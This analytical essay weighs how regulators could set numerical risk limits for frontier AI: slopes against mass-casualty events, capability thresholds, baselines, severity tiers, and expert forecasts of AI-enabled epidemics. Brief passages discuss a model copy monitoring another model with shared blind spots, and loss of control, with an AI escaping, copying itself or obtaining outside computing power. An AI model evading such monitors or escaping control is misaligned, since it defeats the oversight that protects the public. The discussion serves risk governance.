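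Model error therefore gives little reason for stricter AI limits at the probabilities people now quote. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that claimed probabilities of AI disaster are far from tiny. It uses this to answer the objection known as Pascal's mugging, that a large enough imagined disaster could justify any precaution. The correction would matter if a developer claimed a one-in-a-billion risk from releasing its model.

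A steep line also makes model error harder to deal with. If every analysis leaves a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe because the analysis itself may be flawed, nobody can show that a site meets the British line of 10⁻²/N for accidents with more than 10,000 deaths, or the Dutch line of 10⁻³/N² for accidents with more than about 32. Under the Dutch line, the regulator would have to either reject every site that could kill more than about 32 people or ignore the doubt.

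A second, independent argument helps more. If each argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If a catastrophe is still no more than one in 1,000 likely when both fail, the remaining risk falls from one in a million with one argument to one in a billion with two. That is low enough to show compliance with the Dutch line up to 1,000 deaths. Ord and colleagues also recommend that other researchers repeat the calculations independently, and that one team try to demonstrate a danger while another assesses the risk objectively.

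### When no single probability fits the evidence

Decision theorists call it ambiguity when the evidence supports only a range of probabilities. Suppose experts can say only that an accident killing 1,000 people has a frequency between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁵ a year. Another accident kills ten people, and long records put its frequency at 10⁻⁴ a year. The small accident causes 0.001 expected deaths a year, while the large one causes between 0.00001 and 0.01. A planner who uses the highest credible frequency will consider the large accident ten times worse than the small one.

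But if the large accident were a well-recorded type of flood and the small one a fault in a new medical device, the same planner would be stricter about the device. Ambiguity justifies extra caution about unfamiliar hazards, whatever their size. Large accidents usually have shorter records, so a steeper line would often be stricter in the right places, but a margin based on the width of the range would be more accurate.

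The maximin rule goes further by requiring the option whose worst outcome is least bad, regardless of probabilities. It gives little guidance if every option has a terrible worst case, as when an AI model and the pandemic it could prevent might each cause extinction. Cass Sunstein has objected to broad precautionary principles on similar grounds, though he thinks maximin can be sensible when probabilities are unknown and avoiding the worst case requires giving up little.

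The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, building on John Rawls, limits the rule to cases where decision-makers have little reliable information about probabilities and care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees. The other options must also have unacceptable outcomes that could realistically happen. People who think AI could plausibly cause extinction may consider most of these conditions met. The condition about gains is harder to meet, since Jones's planner would accept a considerable risk of extinction to double everyone's life expectancy.

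Ambiguity can also make research valuable. Suppose a model's chance of causing 100,000 deaths is equally likely to be one in a million or one in 1,000. Expected deaths are then 0.1 or 100, averaging about 50. A neutral planner would therefore require a safeguard that removed the risk at a cost equivalent to 20 deaths. If a study first showed which probability was right, there would be a 50% chance that she could skip the safeguard, so the study would be worth about as much as preventing ten deaths. It has this value only if the release can wait for the result.

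### How reliable AI risk estimates are

Public estimates of extinction-level risk from AI differ widely. The two Anthropic employees put it at 10 per cent within ten years, while Ord put it at 10 per cent within a century, so their implied yearly risk is about ten times as high as his. Both estimates are personal judgements and are not based on a record of past events.

Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, describe the modelling of frontier AI risk as at an early stage compared with other safety-critical industries. Modelling is further along for some kinds of misuse, because analysts can start from crimes that already happen. For example, to estimate how AI might affect ransomware attacks on small firms, they can split an attack into steps such as collecting email addresses, writing malicious code and sending convincing messages. They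 estimate how likely each step is to succeed without AI, use test results to judge how much an AI model would help, and combine the estimates. Researchers have used this method in nine models of cyber risk.

There is no relevant historical data on loss of control over an AI system, so analysts may have to rely on expert judgement. Ziosi and colleagues say that the limits of this approach for frontier AI have not been studied enough. They also warn that a numerical score can hide uncertainty and create a false sense of precision.

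Even for misuse, modest uncertainty about each step of an attack adds up to great uncertainty about the whole. Koessler and colleagues divide a biological attack into five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Suppose an analyst gives each stage a 1 in 10 chance of success, which makes the chance of the whole attack succeeding 1 in 100,000. If each estimate could be three times too high or too low, the true chance could be anywhere from about 1 in 24 million to 1 in 410.

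A neutral planner should average over these possibilities, because expected deaths depend on the average rather than the central guess. If each stage is equally likely to be at the top or bottom of its range, independently of the others, the average is about 13 times the central guess. If one misjudgement has pushed all five figures in the same direction, the average is about 120 times the central guess. This supports a substantial safety margin even without any aversion to catastrophes. The margin comes from the uncertainty in the chain, so it would be the same whether the attack killed 60 people or 60 million.

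*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) recommends estimating likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as powers of ten, when historical data is scarce or absent. It also recommends leaving an ample buffer for unforeseen dangers. The EU's Code of Practice already requires a safety margin to cover later improvements in a model, weaknesses in the tests, and safeguards that people get around. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers often leave out such margins.

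### Copies that fail together

Engineers can estimate the reliability of a power grid by combining the failure rates of its generators, transformers and other parts. Wisakanto and colleagues explain that this doesn't work well for modern neural networks, which are hard to divide into parts with separate failure rates. They add that interactions between AI systems can create risks that are difficult to predict by studying each system alone.

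Risk estimates can also miss failures shared by copies of the same model. Suppose a copy controls each of the thousand boilers in the original example, and an analyst correctly estimates that ordinary, independent failures cause 0.001 expected deaths a year. But the analyst misses a one in 10,000 yearly chance that an unusual input makes every copy fail on the same day. That adds 0.1 expected deaths a year, a hundred times the original estimate, all from an event that would kill 1,000 people.

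If each boiler instead had its own control system, with a separate one in 10,000 chance of a hidden fault, the estimate would also omit 0.1 expected deaths, but those deaths would almost always happen one or two at a time. Both arrangements would exceed the British line by a factor of about ten. The separate systems would exceed the Dutch line by a factor of about 100, and the copies by a factor of 100,000. Because the omitted expected deaths are equal, a neutral planner should correct both estimates by the same amount. Shared faults justify treating the copies more strictly only if one already thinks deaths are worse when they happen together.

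Shared faults can also undermine safeguards, which matters to a neutral planner too. Suppose a model makes a dangerous mistake in one of every 1,000 tasks, and a second copy that monitors it misses one in 1,000 of those mistakes. If their failures are independent, a mistake gets through once in a million tasks. If the monitor has the same blind spot for a tenth of the first copy's mistakes, one gets through about once in 10,000 tasks. A developer who relies on the first figure is treating two arguments as independent when one flaw can defeat both, an error that Ord and colleagues warn about.

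### How strict limits can distort the estimates

Strict limits can make risk estimates worse by rewarding optimism. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies could exploit the uncertainty in these estimates to get the results they want. In the five-stage attack, an analyst who halves the probability of each stage lowers the total by a factor of 32, and each change may look defensible by itself. A steeper line increases the temptation to do this because it requires a much lower probability for the largest disasters. A company that honestly reports a range from one in a million to one in 1,000 could fail, while a competitor that claims one in a billion with a weaker argument passes.

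Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates or require companies to use a larger and more diverse group of outside assessors. Different assessors could also judge different stages of an attack without seeing how their answers affect the total. This would make a single bias less likely to distort every stage, but it would not help if all the assessors relied on the same misleading test of the model.

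The benefits of a model are uncertain as well. Suppose that releasing one now instead of next year would cause ten expected deaths on the central estimate, and the regulator raises this to 100 to allow for uncertainty. Earlier release would also speed up medical research and save either five or 500 lives, with equal probability. If the regulator uses a middling guess of 50, the model fails because the benefits fall short of the 100 deaths. If she averages the benefits, as she should average the harms, the figure is about 250 and the model passes. A regulator who adds a margin only to the harms is therefore not being cautious about deaths from delay.

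Weitzman faced the same difficulty with climate policy. Nuclear power and geoengineering also have fat tails, and he did not know how to compare them with the tail of climate change. For AI, Koessler and colleagues describe a trade-off between wrongly allowing dangerous models and wrongly blocking acceptable ones, which better estimates could ease but not remove. A company can usually release a delayed model later, but nobody can undo a mass-casualty disaster. That favours waiting when better evidence will arrive soon, although delay is also irreversible for patients who die before a new treatment reaches them.

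## From a group-risk limit to a capability threshold

A developer can plan for a delay if it knows in advance which test result would require one. A limit on mass-casualty disasters does not specify that result, because nobody can directly measure the yearly chance that a new model will contribute to an epidemic. Engineers can, however, test whether the model helps a novice grow a virus. A penalty on large disasters would therefore affect most AI developers indirectly, through the test results that trigger safeguards.

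### How a risk limit sets a test result

Koessler and colleagues describe how to derive a capability threshold from a risk threshold. A company or regulator first sets a risk threshold for a particular harm. Analysts then model how a capability could lead to that harm and work out how much capability would push the risk over the threshold. That level becomes the capability threshold, and the company attaches safeguards to it that should bring the risk back down.

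Suppose a model is allowed to add at most 10⁻⁷ a year to the chance of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, and analysts expect ten groups a year to try to cause one. The model may then raise each group's chance of success by at most 10⁻⁸. The analysts divide an attempt into stages, estimate how much help would raise the chance of success by that much, and choose a test that only a model capable of giving that help would pass. Any model that passes the test needs the safeguards.

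Koessler and colleagues want the risk threshold to inform decisions without determining them, because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable and, under a strict rule, any wrong estimate could lead to a bad decision. They mention the Dutch nuclear limit as an example of aversion to large accidents. A developer who shared that aversion could build it into the first step of the procedure.

Ziosi and colleagues point out that capability thresholds often neglect outside factors, such as who is trying to cause harm. If the number of groups in the example doubled, the model could give each of them only half as much help before reaching the limit, so the right capability threshold would fall even though the model had not changed.

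The companies that would have to apply such limits are doubtful about them. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) says that risk thresholds have the most direct link to harm, but that AI lacks the historical data and well-understood failures that make them workable in aviation. The Forum considers capability thresholds an effective compromise. It also sees promise in thresholds that name an intolerable outcome and test whether a model could uniquely enable a scenario leading to it. Such a threshold could specify the size of the disaster without assigning a probability.

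Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) put more weight on safety margins in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the University of California, Berkeley. For biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, a model crosses their threshold if it is substantially more useful to an attacker than the internet, scientific papers and technical manuals. A detectable gain is not necessarily substantial; a 10 per cent gain in accuracy, for example, might call for further tests without being intolerable. They worry that a rule against any measurable gain would discourage developers from measuring carefully. For models that anyone can download, they suggest a threshold as low as halfway to the level of a human expert, because developers cannot withdraw these models after release.

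Their weapons threshold contains no death toll, but they recommend a graded severity scale, with bands such as 0 to 10 and 11 to 100 deaths, which regulators would combine with estimates of likelihood. They do not say how much less likely a disaster must be in each higher band, so a regulator using the scale would still have to choose a slope.

Schuett and colleagues found that AI policy experts broadly support using risk thresholds but agree less about how to use them. The scores below are on the survey's scale from −2 to 2.

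| Statement about risk thresholds | Average score |
|---|---|
| Companies should examine a model further if it exceeds one | 1.49 |
| They should inform decisions about release | 1.22 |
| Different types of harm should have different thresholds | 1.22 |
| They should help set capability thresholds | 0.56 |
| There should be more than two tiers | 0.50 |
| Exceeding one should not lead to a strict decision rule | 0.00 |
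| There should be a single threshold for unacceptable risk | −0.67 |

The survey's types of harm were categories such as deaths and economic damage, so the support for separate thresholds does not show how experts would compare 60 deaths with 60 million. Participants from companies also gave the idea of deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds an average score of −0.08, compared with 0.70 from everyone else, although only about a fifth of the participants worked in the private sector.

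Even people who want companies to publish numerical limits may assume a slope without noticing. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives OpenAI's Preparedness Framework a score of 0 per cent on whether it expresses risk tolerance as severity multiplied by probability, with a number for each. The low score is fair, since the framework gives no probabilities. But severity multiplied by probability is expected harm, so the criterion implies a slope of 1. A company that published a complete line with a slope of 2 would be just as precise but might not meet the criterion.

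### An illustrative calculation

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose a regulator takes HSE's criterion for a single industrial site, 50 deaths at a frequency of 2 × 10⁻⁴ a year, and extends it to larger disasters using a slope of either 1 or 2. Suppose also that one AI capability adds 10⁻⁴ to the annual chance of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, and another adds 10⁻³ to the annual chance of a cyberattack that kills 1,000, perhaps by cutting off power to hospitals.

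| | Epidemic, 100,000 deaths | Cyberattack, 1,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Added chance per year without safeguards | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻³ |
| Added expected deaths per year | 10 | 1 |
| Limit with slope 1 | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Reduction needed with slope 1 | 1,000-fold | 100-fold |
| Limit with slope 2 | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Reduction needed with slope 2 | 2,000,000-fold | 2,000-fold |

With a slope of 1, the epidemic needs a reduction ten times as large as the cyberattack does, and each then causes 0.01 expected deaths a year. With a slope of 2, the epidemic needs a reduction a thousand times as large as the cyberattack does. If the company achieved the reductions for both events, the cyberattack would then cause 100 times as many expected deaths as the epidemic.

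The slope also affects how a company divides a limited safety budget. Suppose it can afford five safeguards, each of which cuts one of the two risks tenfold. A neutral company would put three on the epidemic and two on the cyberattack, which exactly meets both limits and leaves 0.02 expected deaths a year. A company that followed the steeper line could not meet either limit. It would come closest by putting four safeguards on the epidemic and one on the cyberattack, which would leave each risk at 200 times its limit. Expected deaths would be about 0.1 a year, five times as many as under the neutral plan. Supporters of the penalty would have to argue that making the epidemic ten times less likely justifies those extra deaths.

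For some models, the steeper line may amount to a ban. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that a single flaw defeats every safeguard against the epidemic, adding more safeguards cannot cut the risk by much more than 1,000-fold. That reduction is about enough to meet the limit with a slope of 1, but it leaves the risk 2,000 times too high with a slope of 2. The company could then comply only by removing the capability or withholding the model.

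The effect on a capability threshold can be just as large. Suppose a score of 80 on a test of laboratory skills corresponds to the 10⁻⁴ epidemic risk, and each ten-point drop makes the risk ten times smaller. The threshold would be a score of 50 with a slope of 1 and about 17 with a slope of 2. If a similar test for cyberattacks worked the same way, the same change in slope would lower its threshold from 60 to about 47. If the company's framework included only these scores, readers could not tell whether a threshold of 17 came from a penalty on large disasters, a pessimistic model of the attack or a low tolerance for all risks.

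The point where the two lines meet is also a choice. They meet at 50 deaths here because HSE happened to give a figure for 50. If they met at 1,000 deaths, the steeper line would allow the epidemic a frequency of 10⁻⁹, 20 times as high as when they meet at 50. It would also be looser than the neutral line for disasters with fewer than 1,000 deaths. A regulator who wanted extra caution only about very large disasters could keep a slope of 1 up to some number of deaths and use a steeper line above it.

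### What forecasts of AI-enabled epidemics imply

Published forecasts of epidemic risk are far above the figure in the example. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarizes a 2025 study of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. The median expert estimated a 0.3 per cent chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. That median rose to 1.5 per cent if AI matched the best of several teams of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. The tournament forecasters gave similar answers.

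Most participants did not expect AI to reach that level until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, found that OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025. A developer who used these experts' dates to decide when to prepare safeguards would have been at least five years late.

The rise from 0.3 to 1.5 per cent is 120 times the added epidemic risk in the example. To meet the limit, the rise would have to be cut by a factor of 120,000 with a slope of 1, or 240 million with a slope of 2. The rise may overstate the risk that any one model adds, because a world in which AI troubleshoots like a leading virologist probably has other powerful AI tools too. But even if one model accounted for only a thousandth of the rise, its added risk would be 120 times the neutral limit (slope 1).

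The experts thought safeguards could remove most of the added risk. In another scenario, AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus, which raises the median forecast to 1.25 per cent. The forecast falls to 0.4 per cent if developers keep their models closed and protect them against attempts to bypass their safeguards, and the law requires companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders. The added risk then falls from 0.95 to 0.1 percentage points. Part of that reduction comes from screening by the DNA and RNA companies, so AI developers could not achieve all of it alone.

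The remaining 0.1 percentage points are still 10,000 times the neutral limit. A neutral line high enough to allow that risk would also allow two events a year with 50 or more deaths. On these forecasts, the risk from such a capability is far above both limits, so the slope would not change the decision. The slope would matter only for added risks between 5 × 10⁻¹¹ and 10⁻⁷ a year, and forecasts given in tenths of a percentage point are too coarse to show whether a model falls in that range.

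### Added to what?

The experts' baseline of 0.3 per cent, which assumes none of the AI capabilities in the study, is 30,000 times the neutral limit. If the limit applied to the total risk of an epidemic, every model would fail, including one that made epidemics less likely. A limit for AI therefore has to apply to the risk that AI adds, which means choosing a baseline.

Ziosi and colleagues report that developers have compared their models with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's. If the baseline moves with each release, the total risk can grow through a series of increases that are each small enough to pass. European transport regulators similarly require a new system to be at least as safe as existing ones. That works for railways because existing trains are already safe, but nobody has shown that existing AI models are.

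The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes how the Forum's members handled this in mid-2025. Anthropic compared the risk before safeguards with a fixed baseline from 2023. Meta asked whether a model enabled outcomes that existing tools, including other frontier models, did not. Microsoft and Amazon also compared their models with what was already available. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic allowed themselves to relax some protections if a competitor had similar capabilities without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI could do so only if it confirmed that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announced the change publicly and kept stronger safeguards than the competitor.

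The Frontier Model Forum argues that a fixed baseline could handicap careful companies while others continue, and that threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI. This position is reasonable, because if attackers can already get all the help they need from one model, keeping a second, identical model off the market protects nobody.

But both companies could use that argument. Suppose either model alone would raise the annual chance of an epidemic by 10⁻⁴, and the two together would raise it by the same amount. If the other company's model is already counted in the baseline, each company adds nothing and passes the test, although the epidemic is 1,000 times more likely than the neutral limit allows. Raman and colleagues call comparisons with existing models a slippery slope for a similar reason. They think such comparisons are particularly dangerous for downloadable models, because a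 company can't shut down access to them later, as it could with a closed model. With a fixed baseline, both companies would fail, and a regulator could act against both at once.

### Sharing a limit among developers

As with chemical sites, only an industry-wide limit would cap the total risk, and somebody would have to divide that limit among the developers. How to divide it depends on the kind of danger.

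The risks of accidents caused by the models themselves add up roughly as the risks of accidents at chemical plants do. If ten developers share a limit of 10⁻⁷, each could have 10⁻⁸, or the regulator could give larger shares to models that more people use. It could also let developers trade their shares, so that risk is reduced where doing so costs least.

An attacker can look for the model with the weakest safeguards, so misuse does not work this way. Suppose nine developers reduce the added risk of an epidemic to 10⁻⁸ and the tenth leaves it at 10⁻⁴. If attackers find the tenth model, the total remains about 10⁻⁴ despite the other nine developers' efforts. Trading shares would make this worse by letting one developer buy the right to keep weaker safeguards. A minimum standard for everyone makes more sense here. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Google's framework includes a related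 argument that some protections have much less social value unless the whole field adopts them.

### Counting deaths worldwide

HSE's criterion applies to a site that endangers people nearby, but a frontier model can contribute to deaths anywhere. This makes limits on individual risk much less useful. If AI exposed everyone in the world to the one-in-a-million yearly risk that HSE regards as broadly acceptable, there would be about 8,000 expected deaths a year, as many as if an epidemic killed 100,000 people every 12 or 13 years. The limit on group risk would therefore have to provide most of the protection.

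Koessler and colleagues discuss whether a risk threshold should cover harm worldwide, a choice that matters more when the slope is steep. Suppose an epidemic would kill 1,000 people in each of 100 countries. If each government counted only its own dead, it would apply the limit for 1,000 deaths. That limit is 100 times looser than the limit for 100,000 deaths if the slope is 1, and 10,000 times looser if the slope is 2. Counting only national deaths would therefore remove most of the penalty on mass-casualty events, which is where its supporters want it to apply.

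A country that adopted a strict worldwide limit could not enforce it alone. The Netherlands can block a chemical plant on its own territory and so protect the people who would have lived next to it. But if it banned an AI model that remained available elsewhere, an attacker could still use the model to start an epidemic that reached Rotterdam.

### Whether benefits count

Schuett and colleagues found that experts supported applying Britain's three regions of risk to AI. The experts favoured a threshold for unacceptable risk (agreement score 1.25) and a lower one for broadly acceptable risk (0.91), with the ALARP duty applying between the two (0.90).

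Benefits normally cannot justify a risk above the upper threshold, so the slope also determines when they stop mattering. Suppose safeguards reduce the added risk of the 100,000-death epidemic to 10⁻⁸ a year, or 0.001 expected deaths. That is a tenth of the limit if the slope is 1, but 200 times the limit if the slope is 2. With the steeper slope, the regulator would have to reject the model even if it sped up medical research enough to save one life a year, a thousand times the expected deaths.

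Raman and colleagues hold that no benefit can justify an intolerable risk, though they want regulators to give guidance on weighing risks and benefits below that level. Their position is easier to accept if "intolerable" means a one in 100 chance of an epidemic than if it means one in 20 billion, the limit with a slope of 2. Someone who agrees with them therefore has a reason to reserve the absolute limit for high risks and to apply any further aversion to large disasters below that limit, where risks are weighed against benefits.

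Ziosi and colleagues doubt that ordinary cost-benefit analysis suits these decisions, because it handles deep uncertainty and hard-to-quantify harms poorly. They mention an alternative from climate and disaster planning called robust decision making, in which analysts test each option against many possible futures and look for one that performs acceptably in most of them. Analysts could, for instance, compare full release, release to vetted laboratories and a six-month delay under different assumptions about attackers and medical benefits. Release to vetted laboratories might do well because it would keep much of the benefit even if there were many attackers. The method has had little testing on frontier AI.

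### Who sets the limit

Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* compares AI with the nuclear, food, pharmaceutical and aviation industries. In those industries, governments commonly define acceptable risk and developers must show that they meet the standard, with inspections by public or independent bodies. AI developers, by contrast, have mostly set and applied their own limits. The paper adds that governments often introduced such systems late. For example, the United States adopted safety procedures for federally owned dams in 1978, after several serious failures earlier that decade.

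Few experts want companies alone to set the thresholds. In the survey by Schuett and colleagues, that option scored −1.43, the lowest of 98 statements. Leaving the decision to governments alone also scored below zero, at −0.42. The experts preferred panels that include governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people, at 1.08, and were strongly concerned that conflicts of interest could influence the process, at 1.54. Raman and colleagues also reject industry self-regulation, partly because a loss that a rich country could absorb might be catastrophic for a poor one. Koessler and colleagues think regulators are ultimately the most legitimate bodies to define risk thresholds.

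A panel might work better if it did not have to settle every question at once. Whether an epidemic with 100,000 deaths should count more than 100 times as much as a cyberattack with 1,000 is a question of values, which a legislature or a panel of citizens could answer without expertise in virology. Virologists and security experts could then estimate how a model's capabilities affect each risk, and the developer could propose safeguards for outside assessors to check. If the developer did all three tasks, it could choose whatever slope made its estimates acceptable.

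### Severity tiers instead of a slope

A regulator who wants to treat large disasters more strictly could use severity tiers instead of an exact slope. The developer would estimate roughly how many people a capability could help kill, and each higher tier would require more safeguards and better evidence. The broad bands that Wisakanto and colleagues recommend would be precise enough for this. The following tiers are illustrative.

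| Possible deaths | Independent safeguards | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| 50 to 1,000 | one | the developer's own tests, with the average result below the threshold |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | two | outside tests, with the whole range of uncertainty below the threshold |
| 100,000 to 10 million | three | the same, and an outside team fails to defeat the safeguards |
| more than 10 million | four | the same, and a second independent safety argument and government approval |

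The boundary at 1,000 has a precedent. The Frontier Model Forum notes that Britain's National Risk Register classifies an event with more than 1,000 deaths as catastrophic.

Tiers are easier to check than a frequency of 5 × 10⁻¹¹, because an inspector can count safeguards and read test reports, but they still imply a slope. From 1,000 deaths upwards, each full tier in the table covers a hundredfold range of deaths. If the unprotected risk is the same in every tier and each extra safeguard cuts it 100-fold, the tiers are roughly neutral. Matching a slope of 2 would require each extra safeguard to cut the risk 10,000-fold. If each cuts it only tenfold, the slope is 0.5, and the system is more lenient towards large disasters than a neutral line, even though its rules get stricter with each tier. A regulator should therefore measure how well the safeguards work before claiming that the tiers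 penalize large disasters.

The evidence column adds strictness in a different way. Raman and colleagues distinguish between requiring the average estimate of a model's help to be below the threshold and requiring the same of the upper end of the uncertainty range. Suppose the threshold is a gain of ten percentage points in novices' success at a laboratory task, and a study finds a gain of five points, with a range from −3 to 13. The model passes in the lowest tier, which uses the average, but fails in the next, which uses the upper end. If the developer repeats the study with four times as many participants and again finds five points, the range narrows to between 1 and 9, and the model passes in both tiers. A larger study can therefore show that a model meets the stricter requirement, whereas no study of novices could show that an epidemic has a yearly probability below 5 × 10⁻¹¹.

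Tiers would fit into the frameworks that companies already have. The Frontier Model Forum says that in these frameworks, reaching a capability threshold triggers closer scrutiny, and the company then decides whether its safeguards make further training or release acceptable. A regulator could keep the existing capability tests and set a stricter standard for safeguards on capabilities that could kill more people.

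Developers would have an incentive to place a capability just below a tier boundary. Since nobody can distinguish an epidemic that would kill 90,000 people from one that would kill 110,000, the regulator could assign each capability to the highest tier that a credible scenario reaches. This would put many biological capabilities in the top tier, because an epidemic that might kill 100,000 people might also kill 20 million. The regulator would then need to decide how likely the larger death toll must be before it counts, such as one in ten of the epidemics the model could help cause.

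Some of the extra caution about biology may be justified without a penalty. Raman and colleagues suggest setting a firm limit earlier for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons than for cyberattacks, because physical defences usually take longer and cost more than software patches. Like a slope of 2, this shifts effort towards epidemics, but for a different reason. If vaccines became quick to make and software flaws slow to repair, the same reasoning would support stricter limits on cyber capabilities, even if an epidemic could still kill more people.

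Loss of control over an AI system is harder to place in a tier, because the number of deaths may depend on what the system does long after it escapes. A regulator could put it in the top tier by default and let a developer argue for a lower one, for example by showing that a model cannot copy itself or obtain computing power outside the company. The developer would then have to supply evidence about things engineers can test, and the regulator would not have to guess a death toll.
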